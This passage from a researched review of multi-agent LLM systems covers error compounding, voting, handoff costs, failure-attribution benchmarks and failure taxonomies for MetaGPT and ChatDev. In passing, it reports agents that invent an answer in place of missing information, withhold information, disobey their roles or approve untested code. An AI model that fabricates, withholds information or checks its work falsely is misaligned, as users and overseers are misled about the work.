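With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, this comes to about 0.9989, and the success rate for 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A fairly good check therefore improves reliability almost as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

The formula assumes that the check never rejects correct results. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of them, and the software accepts any second attempt without checking it, wrong results replace some correct ones and the 100-step figure falls to 85%.

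It also assumes that the check is as likely to catch one mistake as another. But when the same model does the work and checks it, one misunderstanding can affect both, as when MetaGPT's Engineer writes a program and its tests. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) allows for this by multiplying d by the probability that the checker does not share the cause of the mistake. If the checker shares the cause half the time, d drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the 100-step figure to 57%.

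The detailed theory of checking in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) assumes that a check may fail to give a result but never approves wrong work. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik acknowledge that faulty code can pass a whole set of tests, but they exclude such cases from their theory.

Their theory helps explain why small steps are easier to check. A check that covers several steps clears them all if it passes, but if it fails, it identifies the faulty step only when other checks have already cleared the rest. In their example, a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has an arithmetic slip in the third step. A single check of the whole proof would fail without showing which of the four steps was wrong.

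### Does every step stay equally reliable?

The formula p^n also treats the last step as no harder than the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

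To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the whole history was correct, so length alone did some harm. Larger models were less affected by length, but they were still affected by errors in their earlier answers.

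Wrong answers in the history had no such effect on models trained to reason before answering. For the other models, removing the earlier history helped. A workflow that starts a fresh agent for each step also removes that history, so it can keep p from falling as the task goes on. But a fresh agent can't notice and undo an earlier mistake, a possibility that p^n also doesn't account for.

### A million steps without an error

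Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to its limit. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER gives each agent a single move. Its designers deliberately avoid human job titles like those in CAMEL and MetaGPT, and define an agent's role as its one small subtask. Each move works like this:

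1. An agent receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current positions of the disks.
2. It writes the next move and the positions that result.
3. The software discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The software collects more answers to the same question until one is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning positions to the next agent.

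Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formatted answers, which many systems try to repair, because they found that rambling or bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 overlong ones.

The voting has no separate check, so it relies on the right answer being the most common one. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If a single vote is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

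1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each sampled answer is correct with probability p = 0.999 and an answer wins once it leads by k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the system completes the million-step puzzle 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.99, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle, but a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per step.

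MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and got every move right. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Giving each agent several moves would have made the voting much more expensive, because two answers would count as the same only if every move matched.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied a known strategy, each position had one right move under that strategy, and software could compare two answers exactly. The disk positions also gave the next agent all the information it needed. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan over a very long run.

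The errors also rarely coincided. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never failed on the same step both times. Independence matters a great deal in a run this long. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, if one mistake in 1,000 had a cause that affected every vote, we would expect about one wrong move in the whole run, no matter how many votes the system collected.

### Steps that a vote can't fix

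In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n = 13. With OpenAI's o4-mini, step-by-step voting solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13.

Most of the moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If a single vote is right 40% of the time, requiring an answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one to 23%. The next agent receives only the new position, so it cannot detect that the previous move was a mistake.

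When the first votes on a move disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The software then takes its votes for the current move from those plans. The success rate for n = 13 rose from zero to 76%. Different models also performed poorly on different moves, so a vote among several models might help too.

### Attention tax and handoff tax

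A designer therefore has to decide how much work to give each agent. Anchan and Sen compare one agent that keeps its whole history with a chain of agents that each start fresh from a short note. The single agent makes more mistakes as the text it has to read grows, which they call an attention tax. The chain has a handoff tax, because a note may leave out something the next agent needs.

Each tax is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of success, so losses from different steps can be added. A handoff tax of 0.02 multiplies the chance of success by e^(−0.02), or about 0.98.

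In the simplest version of their model, each extra token of text raises the loss at a step by λ. Let each step add u tokens to the history, and let each note contain s tokens. At step t, the single agent has ut tokens to read in addition to the task description, and a fresh agent has s + u. The single agent's extra loss at that step is therefore

λ[u(t − 1) − s].

A chain with one agent per step needs L − 1 handoffs for L steps, and each handoff costs h. Adding up the single agent's extra losses from step 2 to step L, then subtracting the handoff taxes, gives the chain's advantage:

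(L − 1)(λuL/2 − λs − h).

The chain does better when this is positive, which means when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λu).

For example, suppose an agent checks a ledger of transactions. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, each note is 300 tokens long, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so one agent is better for up to 21 transactions and a chain is better for 22 or more. If h were 0.05, the crossover would be at 52.

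There may also be no crossover. If a model is equally accurate however much it has read, each handoff only reduces reliability, so the chain never does better. Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument for single agents depends on this assumption. If accuracy falls and then levels off, a chain with one agent per step eventually does better only if the single agent's extra loss late in the run is greater than h.

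Agents that handle several steps each can still make a chain worthwhile when that condition fails, since each of them avoids the attention tax on several steps for the price of one handoff. In the simple version, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about

√(2h/(λu)),

or four to five transactions in the ledger example. The agents don't need different roles for any of this. A single agent that writes itself a note and clears its history after every five transactions counts as a chain in the model.

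Anchan and Sen use the model to explain why the human-designed system in Jwalapuram and colleagues' study succeeded. The task mixed several investors' transactions into long tables of prices, and the system assigned separate agents to each investor and gave them only the relevant data. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. The older GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, perhaps because it made too many mistakes even when it had little to read.

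### Testing the model on ledgers

Anchan and Sen also tested their predictions on computer-generated ledgers, using the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Agents had to report the new balance after every transaction. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. For example, a transaction releasing a hold gave the hold's number but not its amount. One system used a single agent for the whole ledger. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

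The researchers first measured the two taxes. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when it had fewer than 2,000 tokens to read, and 71% when it had more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they ran twelve transactions on a separate set of ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once continuing the same conversation and once starting from a note. After adjusting for the difference in length, they found a tax of 0.036 per handoff. They used these measurements to predict a crossover at ten transactions and each system's success rate on longer ledgers.

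Both systems processed 100 ledgers of each length. The first four columns of results count a ledger as a success if every update was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly. These columns leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong. The last two columns require only that the final balance was right.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed | Single agent, final balance | Chain, final balance |
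|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The chain won at every length, and the predictions were at most nine points off. This is good evidence that fresh starts helped this model on this task, but the chain still got the final balance wrong on 90% of the longest ledgers. The experiment included no ledgers short enough to show the single agent winning. The estimate of the handoff tax was imprecise (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18). The researchers also chose their analysis method only after the runs were complete.

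Extra computation doesn't explain the result on the longest ledgers, where both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger. The single agent read ten times as much as the chain because it reread its growing history at every step. On ledgers with 20 transactions, however, the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes.

How much a long history hurts also depends on what counts as a failure. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The same model's rate of wrong answers rose only from 5.5% to 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Nearly all of those replies contained the right number, so a parser like MetaGPT's would have rejected replies that a person would have accepted.

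### Does a harder task favour more agents?

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a task by its depth, d, and its width, w. Depth is the number of steps in sequence, and width is the number of different skills that each step needs. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, a single agent completes the task with probability

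(q^w)^d.

Now let N agents attempt every step, and let another agent pick the right answer with probability r whenever at least one of them has found it. The team's probability of success, in the form that the proofs use, is

[r(1 − (1 − q^w)^N)]^d.

Tang and colleagues prove that, whenever the team is better than the single agent, its relative advantage grows toward a limit of (rN)^d − 1 as width increases and grows without limit as depth increases.

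The result depends heavily on r, the chance that the selector recognises a right answer when there is one. Suppose one agent gets a step right 90% of the time. With three independent agents, at least one is right 99.9% of the time. If the selector always recognises the right answer, the chance of getting all ten steps of a task right rises from 35% to 99%. If r is only 90%, the team gets 89.9% of steps right, slightly fewer than the single agent, and it falls further behind as steps are added.

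The proof also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, and it doesn't limit the team to the single agent's budget. The model has no attention tax and no handoffs, so Anchan and Sen argue that it shows the value of making several attempts at a step but gives little evidence about dividing up a task.

Using Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Tang and colleagues compared a single agent with multi-agent debates on 900 mathematics problems and 2,500 writing tasks. The debates' relative advantage grew with both depth and width, but more with depth. On the writing tasks, text quality was similar, but the single agent left out required keywords more often. The two setups were not given equal computation, and relative gains can mislead on hard tasks, where a rise from 1% to 2% is a 100% gain.

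### Which tasks suit fixed steps?

Fixed steps work best when the designer already knows how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues took the division as given and left open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way. Yu and colleagues object that scientific research doesn't come already divided, because the intermediate goals and relevant sources emerge during the work. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to split up large multiplications. The results were promising, but the parts of a multiplication problem are already well known.

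Quick checks matter because the software has to run one after every step. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a ledger balances or that code passes its tests, but checking whether a requirements document describes what the customer wants may require asking the customer.

The information passed between steps must also be small enough to hand over in full. In the 100-transaction ledgers, a failure chance of about 3.6% at each of the 19 handoffs would limit the success rate to about 50%, even if the agents made no other mistakes. Over a million handoffs, a one-in-a-million chance of losing something important at each one would reduce the success rate to 37%. MAKER avoided this by passing on the complete state of the puzzle instead of a summary.

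MetaGPT's pipeline only partly meets these conditions. Its sequence is known and its Engineer can easily test code, but it has no comparable check on the requirements or the design. With just five roles, errors have few steps to build up over, but five steps that each succeed 90% of the time produce a good result only 59% of the time. The case for fixed steps is strongest in the Engineer's work, because a large program may need dozens of files and MetaGPT can run tests as the Engineer works.

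## Are fixed-role systems easier to predict and debug?

A fixed-role system can be easier to debug than a free agent even if it makes as many mistakes. In a pipeline like MetaGPT's, a developer knows which steps will run, and each step produces a document of a known type with a single author. If the result is wrong, the developer can check each document against the one before it and rerun the pipeline from the last correct one. A free agent also leaves a record, often a much longer one, but it has no predetermined place for each decision.

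### Tracing a wrong winning rule

In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to make a row of five. Suppose that a user asks a team like MetaGPT's for a version in which exactly five in a row wins and a longer row doesn't count. The finished game runs smoothly, but it declares a winner after a row of six. The team's documents contain the following:

| Document | Author | Winning rule |
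|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Product Manager | Exactly five in a row |
| System design | Architect | The function has_won returns true for five or more in a row |
| Task list | Project Manager | Write has_won to return true for five or more |
| Code | Engineer | Accepts five or more |
| Tests | QA Engineer | Expect a row of six to win |

The developer can find where the mistake began without reading every document, because each one builds on earlier ones and a mistake carries into later documents unless someone corrects it. The developer opens the system design and finds the wrong rule, then opens the requirements and finds the right one. The mistake therefore first appears in the design, which the Architect wrote. If the last of n documents is wrong, halving the range with each check finds the first wrong one in at most log₂ n checks, rounded up.

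After correcting the design, the developer can run the later roles again without changing the requirements. Correcting only the code would leave the wrong rule in the design, and the error could return in the next version. The developer can also add fields for the shortest and longest winning row to both documents and have software compare the values before the Engineer starts.

Now suppose the Product Manager writes "five or more" in the requirements. Every field is filled in, the parser accepts every document, the documents agree with one another and the tests pass. The developer can find the mistake only by comparing the requirements with the user's request. If the user asked only for "a gomoku game", even that comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake. People play gomoku under both rules, so the team should have asked which one the user wanted.

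### Checking form and checking content

In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured form and content separately. Their system turns requirements into a chain of engineering models for an underwater vehicle. It extracts the main concepts, defines a small modelling language, writes a program that builds a model of the vehicle in that language, and describes the safety controller's behaviour.

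In the multi-agent version, one agent drafts each artefact, others check and tidy it, and a repair agent corrects it if it fails a software check. In the single-agent version, one call to the model produces each artefact. Wei and colleagues ran both versions ten times with each of three models. The table gives the single-agent result first and the multi-agent result second:

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-max | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
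|---|---|---|---|
| Language definition is syntactically valid | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Program builds a valid model | 0/10 → 10/10 | 0/10 → 4/10 | 0/10 → 0/10 |
| Concepts match the reference | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Language elements match the reference | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Behaviour matches the reference | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

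Wei and colleagues credit the check-and-repair loop for the improvement in syntactic validity. The single agent using Qwen left out a required line at the top of the definition in every run, and the loop usually put it back. They didn't test a single agent with the same software check and a chance to repair its work, which might have fixed the line too. The result therefore supports checking artefacts more than it supports dividing the work among roles.

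The other results don't show a consistent benefit. DeepSeek went from no working programs to ten, but Qwen's improvement could be due to chance, and Sonnet never produced a working program. Sonnet's extra agents also tended to add too much, which made its language definitions less accurate. Wei and colleagues made 15 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. After a standard correction, three gains and two losses remain significant, but DeepSeek's rise in syntactic validity from 0.50 to 1.00 does not.

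Sonnet's definitions were always syntactically valid, but none of its programs built a valid model from them. Even formal verification could miss errors in content. A verification tool showed that the vehicle's controller couldn't get stuck, but the pipeline had first replaced conditions such as a minimum distance from an obstacle with true-or-false variables, so a wrong distance in the requirements would have passed the check. People then had to put the real conditions back.

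The study gives better support for tracking how artefacts depend on one another. The system links each requirement to the parts of the later models that it affects. When Wei and colleagues changed each of 18 requirements for the controller, in ten runs per model, the software identified exactly the right part every time. In a separate test, six people took 35 to 62 minutes to trace one change by hand, but only about a minute to check the software's answer. In the gomoku example, a developer could follow such links from the winning rule to the function that applies it, but couldn't use them to check whether the rule was right.

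### Which agent caused the failure, and at which step?

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step that caused a failure. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a typical example of why this is difficult. An agent reports that a web search found nothing, so it looks responsible, but an earlier agent had made the query too narrow.

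The main benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent generated 126 of these systems, each to answer one question, and each system supplied one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents that can browse the web and read files.

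The benchmark asks for the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run that would follow if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several pairs qualify, the benchmark uses the earliest. Three experts decided which step this was by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. They spent 84 hours on the task and were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers.

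Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors, either from the whole log at once or by judging one step at a time. Several groups improved on those results in 2026:

- EMFA, from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then looks for errors that spread and for loops in which agents make no progress.
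- ReCast, from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal activity.
- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models with ordinary prompts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The GPT-4o results are from the tests in which the model did not see the correct answer to the original question.

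| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| ReCast | – | 45.4 | – | 33.3 |
| Best newer model with an ordinary prompt | 66.7 | 52.4 | 82.1 | 39.3 |

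The last row takes the best of twelve models in each column. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 generated and 28 hand-built runs, so 39.3% means 11 correct answers out of 28, and its lead over EMFA may be due to chance. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got 53.2% of steps right on the generated systems and 24.1% on the hand-built one, but its method was also given the correct answer to the original question.

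Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2025, but even the best methods miss the decisive step in most of the hand-built system's failures. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that, in tests with a small model, many wrong guesses were off by more than 30 steps.

Who&When doesn't show that hand-built systems are harder to debug. Wang and colleagues report that logs from the hand-built system, Magentic-One, average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the generated systems, so an error could be in far more places. Who&When also doesn't compare fixed workflows with free ones. Magentic-One's specialists have fixed jobs, but unlike in MetaGPT's pipeline, a coordinating agent directs their work and can change the plan.

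The best methods identify the agent that made an error more often than the step where it happened. This is still relevant to the argument for fixed roles because, in a pipeline where each role acts once, identifying the agent also identifies the step. However, the developer may then have to search a long document for the error.

EMFA's results also suggest that known dependencies help with debugging. When Liao and colleagues had a model pick suspicious steps without tracing errors or loops, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the generated systems and from 32.8% to 19.0% on the hand-built one. EMFA needs a model to reconstruct which step used which information, whereas MetaGPT's subscriptions already record much of this.

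Roles that stay the same across runs also let a developer look for patterns in failures. Zhang and colleagues' methods often misidentified the agent responsible for an individual failure, but across all the Magentic-One runs they correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. Such statistics would be harder to collect for agents that exist for only one task.

### When the earliest mistake isn't the cause

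In the gomoku example, the earliest mistake was the one to fix, but Wang and colleagues describe a Magentic-One run in which a later mistake was decisive. The system had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned an incomplete description of the language, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed it on. At step 12, another agent made up an answer instead of looking for the missing information. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, step 12 is the decisive error because correcting either earlier step would have helped but would not have been enough.

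A developer might reasonably prefer to improve the web search anyway. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat attribution as a rigid labelling task, and introduces one that allows several explanations of a failure. Some of the answers that lower a method's score on Who&When may therefore still have helped a developer.

Errors that researchers plant are much easier to find than natural ones. Who&When Pro, which *CatchBench* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 runs with planted errors. After training on some of these runs, ReCast found the right step in 91.4% of the test runs. The benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) contains natural failures and gives a fuller view of each run than other benchmarks do. On it, ReCast found only 35.7% of the steps for CaptainAgent's systems and 27.0% for Magentic-One. A developer who tests a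 debugging tool only on planted errors will probably overestimate how well it works.

### Errors inside successful runs

Failure attribution starts with failed runs, but successful runs contain errors too. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studied implicit failures, which are local errors that don't determine the outcome on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for them in 1,828 runs from nine combinations of system and test, and found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Two people reviewed 73 of the errors, and both agreed with the model on 64. They also found some errors that the model had missed.

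Many of the errors were harmless, or the agent that made them corrected them or worked around them. But in successful runs, 51 of the 225 errors carried over into later work uncorrected. A developer who checks only the final result would miss these errors, and the same errors might matter on another task.

Fixed roles didn't reliably prevent hidden errors. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the model found 33 errors in 21 runs of MetaGPT but only one in 42 runs of ChatDev, though both systems use fixed roles. MathChat, in which an assistant solves problems through conversation, had 241 errors in 168 runs, slightly fewer per run than MetaGPT. MetaGPT's error rate was much closer to MathChat's than to ChatDev's, but the fixed-role samples are small.

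Huang and colleagues also tested whether correcting one error could rescue a failed run. They restored the system to the point of the error, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a corrected step, and let the system continue. As a control, they continued from the same point without changing anything. The table shows how often failed runs then succeeded:

| System and test | No change | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|
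| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

This is good evidence that a developer can often repair a MetaGPT run by correcting a single step. But MathChat did almost as well on the same test, so fixed roles don't seem to be the reason. Gemini may also have been much better at the questions than the model running the system, and a corrected step could supply most of the answer. Repairs also carried a risk, because when Huang and colleagues corrected errors in successful MetaGPT runs, 91.7% still succeeded, compared with 98.0% when they changed nothing.

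### Do fixed-role systems vary less between runs?

None of these studies ran a fixed-role system and a free agent repeatedly on the same tasks to compare how much their runs varied. The nearest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who replayed successful runs unchanged. MetaGPT succeeded again in 98.0% of its replays, ChatDev in 96.3% and Magentic-One in 36.7%.

However, the first two systems were answering multiple-choice questions, while Magentic-One was doing open-ended research. MathChat succeeded again in every replay on MMLU but in only 82.0% on olympiad problems, so the task makes a difference even when the system stays the same. The replays also started partway through a run and compared only the final outcome, so they don't show whether a system would take the same steps if restarted from the beginning.

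In Wei and colleagues' repeated runs, with the model's random sampling turned off, a single agent using DeepSeek produced a syntactically valid language definition in five of ten runs, while the multi-agent version did so in all ten. A check can therefore make the form of an output more predictable. But the single agent also followed fixed stages, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent without them would vary.

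### What an agent has no way to do

Enforced limits let a developer predict some things with more confidence. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that uses such limits to separate two kinds of review. A Composer writes a draft from source documents. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects unsupported claims. A Critic, which has no access to the sources, then judges whether the draft is clear and complete.

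Waites withholds the sources from the Critic because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to explain it. The Critic has no function for retrieving them. If an invented claim gets through, the developer knows that the Critic couldn't have checked it against the sources, and can start with the Corroborator. If the Critic were only instructed not to look at the sources, the developer would have to read its trace to find out whether it had looked.

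The study doesn't show how much this improves the documents. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and labelled 52% fabricated, meaning they contained at least one unsupported claim. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but a checker that guessed at random could produce the same split. Waites also didn't compare the system with one whose Critic was merely told to ignore the sources. All the results come from one family of models, and the system itself drafted the paper.

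The separation may also be incomplete. The Critic can retrieve feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, and those reports may quote or describe the sources. A developer relying on an access limit has to check every way the information could reach the agent, including messages from other agents.

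## How do fixed-role systems fail?

In a study of more than 1,600 runs, agents failed much more often by repeating finished work, ignoring part of the task or checking the result badly than by stepping out of their fixed roles, which was rare. Weak models cause some of these failures, but a fixed structure also causes failures of its own.

### The most common failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, into 14 types. To find the types, six experts read 150 traces without a predefined list of failures. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

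OpenAI's model o1 labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. The shares below therefore depend mostly on o1's labels.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
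| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | 1.5% |
| Between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking | Incorrect check | 9.1% |
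| | Missing or incomplete check | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, since they add up to 100%. Repeated steps were about ten times as common as disobeyed roles, and bad or missing checks together made up 17.3% of failures. Lost history and withheld information together made up less than 4%, but this may be an undercount because annotators have to notice what is missing from a message. Cemri and colleagues add that missing information can look much the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the software lost it.

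How well agents keep to their roles depends partly on the model, as CAMEL's role flipping suggested. With CodeLlama 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, agents disobeyed their roles in 45 of 100 ChatDev runs and 12 of 100 MetaGPT runs. With the larger and newer Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, they did so in 4 ChatDev runs and 1 MetaGPT run.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev beside freer systems

Each framework had its own typical failures. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. The system often stopped too early, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that the lack of a predefined workflow made it harder to tell when the work was finished. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent system, tended to repeat steps. MetaGPT and ChatDev generally had fewer total failures, which the researchers link to the explicit checking roles in both systems.

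The researchers warn against treating these results as a ranking, because the tasks differ. MetaGPT and ChatDev used GPT-4o to write simple programs such as tic-tac-toe. HyperAgent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix bugs in real software, and Magentic-One answered research questions. MetaGPT may have had fewer failures because its tasks were easier. Only OpenManus had the same tasks and model as MetaGPT and ChatDev, with 30 runs for each system. Its repeated steps are therefore the closest these results come to evidence that a freer system fails differently.

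MetaGPT and ChatDev allow a more direct comparison because both used GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups of failures, but 1.56 times as many in checking. The researchers think that MetaGPT's procedures keep agents closer to the specification, while ChatDev benefits from separate review and testing phases.

The runs with open-weight models show which failures differed. The numbers are runs out of 100 in which the failure occurred:

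| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a finished step | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Stopping too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Missing or incomplete check | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect check | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

With Qwen, ChatDev tended to continue after finishing the task, while MetaGPT tended to stop before finishing it. This fits their stopping rules. ChatDev's agents talk in pairs until one declares the subtask complete, whereas a MetaGPT run ends when no role has new messages to process. Much of this difference disappeared with CodeLlama, because it made most kinds of mistake in both systems.

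The researchers also may not have tested the full version of MetaGPT. They describe agents such as a coder and a verifier, and the log they print comes from a role called SimpleCoder, the programmer's name in DeepWisdom's introductory tutorial. At least some of the runs therefore seem to have used a small tutorial team with no product manager or architect. If so, we can't credit MetaGPT's requirements and design documents for its low rate of design failures, or assume that the full pipeline checks its work as badly as the tutorial team did.

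Not every failure ruins a run. Cemri and colleagues consider failing to recognise when to stop and withholding information especially damaging, because they appeared almost only in failed runs. But the percentages they report for ChatDev and MetaGPT are consistent with a sample of only 60 runs, in which the first failure occurred four times and the second twice. The percentages also suggest that incorrect checks occurred in 10 of 38 failed runs and 4 of 22 successful ones, so a program can turn out well even when nobody has checked it properly.

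### Repairing ChatDev

Agents rarely disobeyed their roles, but ChatDev's chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. As a first repair, Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role prompts. They gave the chief executive the authority to end conversations and told the tester to look for edge cases specific to the task.

The second repair changed ChatDev's structure. The original version moved from one phase to the next without going back. In the new version, the work returns for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies every review or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

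| Version of ChatDev | 32 software tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Better role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% |

On the software tasks, the repairs raised successes from 8 to 11 and then to 13, gains small enough that they could be due to chance. The new structure also allows more rounds of review, and the researchers didn't compare it with the original given the same amount of computation. In the main text, they attribute the larger gain to a new step that checks the program against the user's overall goal, but in the appendix they explain it by describing the loop.

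Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. Some of ChatDev's other mistakes had little to do with which agent was in charge. When the researchers asked for a version of the word game Wordle without a fixed list of words, ChatDev still wrote one with a fixed list. In another task, the reviewing agent kept to its role but approved a chess program because the code compiled, though no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

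The researchers tried similar fixes on MathChat, using 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. Specialised roles did no better than clearer instructions for the original agents. With GPT-4, a better prompt with a section for checking the answer raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%. Dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%.

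### Rejected formats

A system that requires a strict format, such as MetaGPT, may stop when the model gets the format wrong. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found many such failures when putting more than 20 methods into one codebase to compare them fairly.

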